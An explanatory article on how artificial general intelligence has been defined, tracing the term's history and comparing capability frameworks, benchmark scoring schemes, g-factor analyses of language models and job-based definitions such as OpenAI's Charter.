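# Artificial general intelligence: its definitions, the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI", and the Church-Turing thesis

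## Background: three questions behind the label "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can perform well across many kinds of mental work. Most AI systems of the twentieth century could do only one job or a small family of related jobs. Writers disagree about how many kinds of work an AGI must be able to do and how well it must do them, so the term has several definitions. Whether AGI already exists depends partly on which definition one uses.

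People also use the label for things that have little to do with competence. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained in September 2026 that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or want to know whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Others take the label to imply something about what computers could do in principle, regardless of what anyone has built so far. These are separate questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

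### Competence, mind and computability

Competence is the breadth and quality of a system's performance. Suppose the owner of a small firm hires an office assistant and wants to know whether the assistant can answer letters, plan a trip, spot a mistake in an invoice and learn the new booking software. She finds out by assigning the work and checking the results. She could judge a piece of software the same way, without knowing what goes on inside it.

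The question of mind is whether the system has experiences. When a vet presses a dog's sore paw and the dog yelps, nearly everyone believes that the dog feels pain. Nobody believes that a toy dog with a pressure switch in its paw feels pain, even if its yelp sounds identical. Philosophers use "consciousness" for having experiences at all, which means that there is something it is like to be the system. They use "sentience" for the capacity to have felt experiences, especially pleasant or unpleasant ones.

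Computability concerns what a computer could do in principle. A child doing long multiplication follows steps that her teacher can write out in full, and a computer can follow the same steps. The child can also tell from her grandmother's voice on the telephone that something is wrong, but neither she nor her teacher could write down how she does it. The question is whether some list of steps, however long, would always lead to the same verdict. Even if such a list exists, people may never find it, and a real computer may be too slow to finish it during the call.

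A program is a finite list of precise instructions for a computer to carry out. In mathematics, a function is a rule that pairs each input with exactly one output, as multiplication pairs 6 and 7 with 42. A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input, given as much time and memory as it needs. In 1936, Alan Turing used an imaginary device, now called the Turing machine, to prove that some functions are not computable.

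Competence and feeling do not always occur together. A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic, but no one thinks it has feelings, while a mouse probably feels pain but cannot do accounts. Computability is just as loosely related to both. A proof that some program could match the human mind would not make any existing program better at its work. A very capable machine would not settle how people think either, since it might reach its results by methods that no brain uses.

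### Breadth and level

Competence consists of breadth, which is the range of tasks a system can do, and level, which is how well it does them. The two vary independently. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. "Narrow AI" means AI that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, whatever its level. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow AI of a very high level.

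In Musser's account, Agüera y Arcas considers language models general even though engineers train them on a single task, predicting the next word in a large body of text. Playing chess is also a single task, but predicting the next word is special because a program needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about whatever a passage describes to continue any passage that might come up. And because people can put almost any request into words, there is no fixed limit to the jobs they can give it. The early models did many of those jobs badly, so they were general but weak.

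Researchers measure level with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares a benchmark to a student's exam. When a person passes the bar exam, we infer that she can do many things the exam did not cover. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the same score from a machine does not support that inference, because popular benchmarks do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can adapt.

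Breadth is harder to measure because there is no agreed list of all intellectual tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) approach it through ten human mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They want a system to be both highly capable and highly general, and they measure only its competence, meaning what it can accomplish rather than how.

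People are not fully general either. Pennachin and Goertzel point out in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that much of human intelligence is suited to the tasks it evolved for, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Most of us estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract, but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, and told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in nature. Her reason is that mental abilities can work against each other, as when the fast, flexible learning of young children makes them poor long-term planners. This is a good objection to the idea of one all-purpose ability, but a weaker objection to the idea of breadth, because a system could do many kinds of work using many different abilities.

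So "general" has to mean something short of "unlimited", and researchers disagree about what it covers. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field by the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007), sorts the readings. Some researchers mean a system that can solve every problem humans can solve. Others mean one that can solve every computable problem, which makes computability part of the definition of competence. Wang's own systems fit a looser reading, in which a general system can at least try any problem that someone can represent to it. According to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed a machine that solves all problems, though critics often attack that idea.

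### Where the term came from

The aim is some forty years older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), was apparently the first text to contain the words "artificial intelligence", according to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*. They planned for ten men to work for two months on machines that would use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve. In one short paragraph, they used the word "intelligence" to cover both these goals, which concern competence, and the conjecture behind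 the plan, which is much closer to computability. They conjectured that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it.

As late as 1970, Minsky was still predicting that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Some early programs aimed at generality, at least in name. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller goals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve puzzles such as finding the digits that make DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT a correct sum. Pennachin and Goertzel do not count these as truly general problems, since solving them involved no learning.

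General-purpose machines proved very hard to build. According to Wang, mainstream AI retreated from that goal in the 1970s and 1980s and moved towards solutions for particular domains. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson describe a similar narrowing in cognitive science. Programs for medical diagnosis, algebra and chess worked, some of them extremely well, and many of their builders assumed that solving such separate problems would eventually lead to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel think this is true only to a limited extent, because the best way to build one mental faculty in isolation is often a poor way to build it as part of a complete system. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that narrow goals such as game-playing did later help to advance machine intelligence.

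The original aim had become slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who kept pursuing it through the 1990s, told Musser that people had considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase".

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" came from outside this debate, in a paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argued that self-copying molecular-scale factories, or military production fully automated by AI, would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because each would fear falling behind and feel pressure to strike first. He used the term for AI that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would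 otherwise need human intelligence, from running a mine to flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

Gubrud added that such systems need not resemble the brain and "do not have to be 'conscious'". He could be brief about this because his subject was military, and an army that can replace its planners and pilots with machines is dangerous whether or not the machines feel anything. The earliest definition therefore explicitly separates competence from mind, although one of its conditions, the brain's complexity and speed, concerns how powerful the machinery is and does not directly describe what it can do.

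Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers by researchers who still wanted to build broadly capable machines. Goertzel e-mailed friends for title ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give the year as 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel also learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards. Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, told the interviewer Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together. Science News dates the coinage to the middle of the twentieth century. The ambition does date from then, but on this evidence the phrase came later.

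The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, finally came out with a copyright date of 2007. In its preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) said they were naming a body of work that had had no name. They meant, "loosely speaking", AI systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", such as chess programs, diagnostic programs and self-driving cars.

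Learning is the main addition to Gubrud's account. The other is self-understanding, which is harder to classify. It can be read as a form of competence, such as a program's ability to predict which problems it will get wrong. But in the book's opening chapter Pennachin and Goertzel also describe the goal as a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A program can have strengths and weaknesses without having a mind, but worries and feelings require one, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. Gubrud had kept consciousness out of the definition, but the book that made the term known included something very like it.

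### Why the field wanted a new name

Several names were already available, but Goertzel objected to each. His working title was "Real AI", but he told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he dropped it because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought needlessly insulted the people who had built systems like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about minds that goes back to John Searle. Others favored "human-level intelligence", but Goertzel and Pennachin objected that people are good at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine of a quite different design.

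"Artificial general intelligence" avoided these troubles and resembled a respected term in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor of general intelligence, called *g*, though whether *g* is a real property of minds is disputed. Goertzel was never very attached to the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He has pointed out that no real system will be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

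Goertzel freely admits that he also had a practical motive, since a recognised field would make it easier to find money and collaborators for his own projects. About forty researchers came to a first workshop that he and Bruce Klein held in 2006, and he concluded that many people in AI had been pursuing the old aim quietly, for fear that discussing it openly would damage their reputations. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as just the original AI, with a G added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI. Bryson, however, considered the term "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing the meaningful work and everyone else.

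Both descriptions fit a term that its users adopted to gather a community. A label can do that without a precise definition, and the participants in the early meetings never agreed on one. This mattered less when AGI was a distant goal for a few dozen people. But in September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia each declared that AGI was here. Neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

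### One word for all three

The confusion comes from the word "intelligence", which "artificial general intelligence" inherited from "artificial intelligence". In ordinary life, we rarely need to separate the word's meanings. A person who can plan a journey is also conscious while planning it, so "intelligent" can praise someone's performance and also assume that they are conscious. The Dartmouth proposal also used "intelligence" for whatever a machine would have to simulate. These uses rarely conflict when the word is applied to people, but they do when it is applied to machines, and speakers may not notice that they have switched from one to another.

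Three people can agree that "no machine is really intelligent" and mean different things. A teacher may say it because a chatbot has just got a pupil's homework wrong, her neighbour because he thinks the chatbot has no inner life, and a mathematician because she believes no program could ever reproduce human insight. If next year's chatbot gets the homework right, only the teacher has a reason to change her mind.

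## Definitions that compare machines with human abilities

Many definitions of AGI require a machine to perform at "human level", but the phrase doesn't specify which people the machine should be compared with. Most adults cannot translate a sentence from Portuguese into Polish, so a program that gets half the words right is better than the average adult, even though no translation agency would pay for its work. The phrase also doesn't specify which tasks count. A machine may write letters as well as a good secretary but be unable to recall the next day whom they were for. It is also unclear which tools each side may use. An accountant can do in a minute with a spreadsheet what would take her a day with a pencil, so a machine that matches her when she uses a pencil may be far behind her when she uses a spreadsheet.

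Definitions of AGI that compare machines with humans set very different standards. Legg and Goertzel's definition requires a machine to do the mental tasks people can typically do. A table of sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one that requires an AI to surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could be well past the first standard and still far from meeting the second.

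### Percentiles on a grid

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind team that included Legg reviewed nine earlier definitions. They criticized Legg and Goertzel's for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", and proposed six principles for defining AGI. In their view, a definition should concern what a system can do, not whether it thinks like a person or is conscious. It should cover both the breadth and the level of a system's abilities. It should leave out physical tasks but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should also count what a system could do even if nobody has put it to use, rely on tasks that people value in real life, and set out stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

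Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose two columns are narrow and general. A system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled human, "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. They classed Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, as Expert Narrow AI, and ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. They judged that in September 2023 the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so no system yet counted as Competent AGI.

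Morris and colleagues also used the grid to classify earlier views of AGI. They matched Legg's definition with Competent AGI, and OpenAI's, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with Virtuoso AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because of their breadth, a view that Morris and colleagues matched with Emerging AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree on what the machines can do but apply the term to different rows of the grid.

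For each task, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English, and a program that translates Portuguese into Polish would be compared only with people who know both languages. This avoids crediting a program for beating people who cannot do the task at all, but it makes the standard much higher than it sounds. The median person who can draft a contract, for example, is probably a lawyer. If the list of tasks includes many professional skills, even a Competent AGI would have to match an average lawyer, an average chemist and an average translator at once, which no human being can do.

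The columns are cruder than the rows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that generality comes in degrees, and they proposed six: no ability (G.0), a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all of them (G.5). They rated AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, because driving involves many related tasks. They rated both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer, at G.3. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a "broad" column between narrow and general.

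Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right about the two columns, but finer steps have limited value. Morris and colleagues already defined generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, and nobody can measure that range without a list of tasks. Telling G.3 from G.4 requires listing the human cognitive domains and counting how many a system has covered. Morris and colleagues conceded that their grid's ratings would also stay approximate until there was a standard set of tests.

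### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the psychology of human testing. The definition explicitly does not require the combined knowledge of all educated adults, and it leaves out physical skills and economic value.

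The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists who studied how people's results on different mental tests are correlated. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at holding a list of words in mind, so psychologists can group these narrow abilities under a broad one, working memory. They find such groups with a statistical method called factor analysis. Other broad abilities include reasoning and the processing of sounds. The broad abilities also tend to be correlated, and the theory places a general factor, *g*, at the top of the hierarchy. Most major tests of human intelligence now follow the theory.

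Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a tenth of the marks, and scored two OpenAI models.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
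| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
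| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These results are for models from 2023 and 2025 and do not cover GPT-5's successors. The scores are strikingly uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. Its scores also varied within domains. In on-the-spot reasoning, it earned every point for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half the points for induction, and none for adapting to a hidden rule.

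The well-educated adult in this definition is unusually proficient across many subjects. The sample tasks include giving the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, explaining the aims of the Congress of Vienna, solving an integral, repeating a rhythm and finding an out-of-place note in a piece of music. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, not just anyone with a college degree. Many graduates would score lower. The 100% mark is also not based on the results of an actual group of people. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, and the team accepts that graders may arrive at different totals.

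Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for tricks that cover a model's weakness with one of its strengths. A model that stores nothing between conversations can seem to remember if its user pastes all the earlier conversations into the new one. A model that makes up facts can look up the correct ones on the internet. In their view, these methods hide the missing ability without supplying it, and pasting in old conversations becomes unworkable once a job needs weeks of accumulated experience.

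### Ten scores and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, so 57% may not mean that a system is more than halfway to AGI. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The difficulty lies in the arithmetic. With each domain as a percentage, GPT-5's total is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean:

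$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10}=57$$

In this kind of average, ten more points for speed raise the total exactly as much as ten more points for memory, and excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory at all. The geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a zero anywhere makes the result zero. Changing the weights makes no difference unless memory storage gets no weight. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 by the geometric mean.

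Neither figure is satisfactory. The arithmetic mean can be high even when one ability is missing, whereas a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. The geometric mean also changes sharply when a score is near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 39%, although hardly anyone using it would have noticed the improvement. Its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 57.1%.

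Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. Both means belong to one family, the generalized means:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of scores and each *s* is a score. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so a system does well only if its abilities are both high and balanced. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

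The measure shows imbalance better than the plain total does, though its exact values deserve little weight. To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which is why the paper lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. The paper also starts from a total of 58%, not 57%. If zeros are left unchanged, every mean with *p* at or below 0 is 0, so half of the range contributes nothing. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would then get about 36%, compared with 90% from the arithmetic mean. Whether 36% is fairer depends on how badly the missing ability would impair the system in practice, which no formula can determine.

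Fourati cites results from other tests as evidence. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning test. But the match may be coincidental, because easier questions would have raised the scores on those tests without any change in the models.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but a system that keeps nothing from one day to the next cannot build on its experience, so a zero for memory storage should matter more than a zero for speed. Reynolds suggests basing the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in humans. The illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning, and 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, down to 6% for speed.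 They raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, but they undermine the original objection by cutting memory storage from 10% to 7%. Correlations with *g* reflect differences between people, and nearly everyone can store new memories to some degree, so the human data cannot show how much would be lost if the ability were completely absent.

Reynolds's other objection, that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once, holds up better. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and then, after a day's break, 30% on similar problems. A single test would record the 70% and miss the drop. On Reynolds's account, intelligence is a "homeostatic property cluster", a philosopher's term for a set of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because they share ancestors and breed with each other.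 On this view, an evaluator should check whether abilities persist as well as whether they are present.

Reynolds proposes three measures for this. The first is whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives delays and changed conditions, the second is whether it retains what it has been taught across sessions, and the third is whether it makes fewer mistakes when it gets chances to correct them. The first measure relies on correlation, so it ignores the overall level of the scores. If every score halved overnight, the system would still get a perfect mark for stability. The second measure is more useful, and it is directly relevant to the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero.

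Reynolds also points out that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as parts of one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues score them as two domains. This difference affects the averages more than any choice of weights. If they had scored the two together, GPT-5 would have had 4 points out of 20 for long-term memory, or 20%, and no domain would have scored zero. The geometric mean of the nine remaining domains would then have been about 54% instead of 0%. GPT-5 also had several zeros within its domains, such as those for adapting to a hidden rule and for repeating rhythms, and any one of them would make the geometric mean 0% if it counted as a separate domain.

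### Testing against real people

In DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on each of ten faculties instead of giving it a single total. Each score is the percentage of a group of real people whom the system outperforms. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. They would also measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

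The proposed evaluation has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private so that developers cannot train a model on the answers, and an outside party checks the tasks and results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. This sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Finally, the evaluators determine where the system falls within the range of human results for each faculty.

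This scheme compares machines with a different group of people from the one in DeepMind's 2023 scheme. The earlier scheme compared a program that drafts contracts with people who can draft contracts. The new one treats legal knowledge as part of memory and uses adults in general for comparison, most of whom know little law. It therefore sets a much lower standard of skill in specialist subjects. But it sets a higher standard of breadth, because a weakness in any one faculty counts, whereas the 2023 scheme required a given level only on most tasks.

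Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, but they would want further checks because no sample captures everything that people can do. They do not call any of these profiles AGI, and the profiles they draw are of imaginary systems.

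When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they said that good tests were scarcest for five of its ten abilities: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these abilities.

Burnell and colleagues' most debatable choice is to test a whole AI product rather than the model alone. A modern product combines a model with instructions, a search engine, a way to run programs and sometimes other models. They would test these together because companies often do not disclose the parts, the parts may be hard to separate, and nobody uses the model by itself. They admit that this has odd results. The same model counts as more intelligent when engineers build better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. And if a system can search the internet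 during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. As a partial remedy, they would give the human participants the same tools.

This choice could reverse the most important result in the table above. If engineers added a program that takes notes on every conversation and consults them the next day, Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion and keep the memory storage score at zero. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes as part of the system and might well give it a respectable score. An employer who only needs the system to follow yesterday's instructions has reason to side with Burnell and colleagues. But someone who wants to know whether the system can get better at a job over several months should be more careful, because a written record of what happened is not the same as a skill. The best test of that would be to have the system do the job for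 that long, with its notes available.

### Whether AI scores go together as human scores do

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both borrowed their categories from research on people. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is the basis for *g*.

Statisticians measure the strength of the pattern with the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the usual measure of how much people differ. It would capture about 10% of the variance in ten unrelated tests, and 100% if the tests were perfectly correlated. In human data it typically captures 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

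That figure helps show how demanding DeepMind's profiles are. If scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the first component captures 55% of the variance, which is in the middle of the human range. Only one person in eleven would then be above the median on all ten faculties. A machine with that profile would be more evenly capable than the great majority of the people in the sample, and most people would not count as "human-level" if the term required above-median scores on every faculty.

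Psychologists have disagreed about what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy behind every performance. His critic Godfrey Thomson replied that any two tests will draw on some of the same small processes, which would produce the same correlations without any single general ability. Krakauer applies the distinction to machines. If AI scores correlate, the cause may be a general mechanism within the models, or simply that companies train them on much the same text.

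Krakauer treated 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, as if they were people taking an exam made up of 14 published benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing because companies rarely test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. The main analysis therefore used five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and the 19 models that had scores on all five.

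The scores correlated far more strongly than human scores do. The first component captured 90% of the variance. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Krakauer also shuffled the scores 10,000 times and found that the first component in the real data was much larger than chance would explain. No second component passed this test. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, had found a shared factor that captured 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it general achievement, not general intelligence.

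Part of the 90% arises because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated the score expected from each model's release date and analyzed only how far the model scored above or below it. The first component still captured 77%, so models that are good for their date at one of these tests tend to be good for their date at the others.

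The "fall" in the title is the drop in the variance captured by the first component, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all been training larger models on more text, and then began to specialize. After September 2024 the figure drops to 64%, but this is based on only four models and four benchmarks, too few for the shuffling test.

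Seven models is also a small sample, and the correlations may have declined for another reason. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are small and due more to chance, which weakens correlations even if the models are as alike as before. Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once models approach its maximum score, and describes the results in general as provisional.

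Krakauer also examined what remained after subtracting the first component. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, but seven of the ten pairs were now negatively correlated. These negative correlations are weak evidence for the hidden trade-offs Krakauer infers from them, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. When five tests contribute almost equally to the first component, as these did, subtracting it forces the remainders for each model to add up to about zero, so if one is above zero, the others must on average be below it. The remaining correlations then have to average about −0.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive still suggest that reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills in these models.

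A strong general factor would not make a model general in the sense of the definitions above. It describes how models differ on the chosen tests, and the five main ones were all written tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code. None required a model to remember a conversation from the day before. If every model scored zero on a test of long-term memory, there would be no differences to analyze, so models could lack such memory completely and the first component could still be 90%. A person who passes a hard mathematics exam almost certainly has long-term memory too, but, as with the bar exam, the same inference fails for machines.

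For the same reason, a weakening general factor is not evidence that AGI is getting further away. Models could improve at every task and still become less alike in their strengths. If they all eventually had perfect scores on every test, the general factor would disappear, because their scores would no longer differ. Krakauer nevertheless concludes that the trend is not towards AGI, and would rather speak of the many dimensions of intelligence.

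## Definitions based on work and money

Some definitions of AGI are based on the jobs a machine can do rather than on its mental faculties. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in an article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. A program would pass the employment test if it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Until then, the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress.

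Nilsson's lecture slides on the test list sample jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so he evidently counted physical work. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares his test with two others. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's "robot college student test", it has to enroll at a university, take classes as human students do and get its degree. MIRI considered the employment test more demanding than either. A student needs only one degree, whereas nobody can do more than a few of the thousands of jobs in a modern economy.

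Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard. In the largest series, run by Katja Grace and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, gives the median forecast from the 2023 survey as 2047. The same survey's median forecast for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

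Both survey questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, reading full automation as requiring businesses to use the machines. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Wording alone can therefore change AGI forecasts by decades, probably because respondents find it easier to imagine a machine doing any one task than replacing a surgeon entirely.

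### What the OpenAI Charter leaves open

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Every part of this definition can be read in several ways, so it is less measurable than it sounds.

Whether a system is "highly autonomous" depends on how long it must work without help, which could be an hour or a year, and on how often it may fail. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, the model could work independently for 12 hours if the required success rate was 50%, but for only 70 minutes if it was 80%. A company that can easily check the results and throw away the bad ones might call this highly autonomous, but a hospital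 would not. Sarma and colleagues drop the autonomy condition and define AGI mainly by how well a system performs tasks.

The Charter doesn't specify which humans a system must "outperform", a problem it shares with the definitions based on human abilities. Morris and colleagues interpret the word as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the Charter itself gives no figure. It doesn't mention cost either. A program that translates contracts exactly as well as a good translator, for a hundredth of the price, fails on a literal reading because it only equals her work, yet it will probably take most of her customers. Nilsson's "acceptably" and the "at or above human level" of Sarma and colleagues both avoid this odd result.

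"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to interpret, because "most" can refer to the number of jobs or to their value. Suppose an economy has ten workers, eight who earn $30,000 a year and two who earn $200,000. The two high earners receive $400,000 of the $640,000 total, or 62.5%. A machine that can do only their jobs does most of the work by value but only a fifth of the jobs. The reverse is true of a machine that can do only the other eight jobs, which account for 37.5% of the value.

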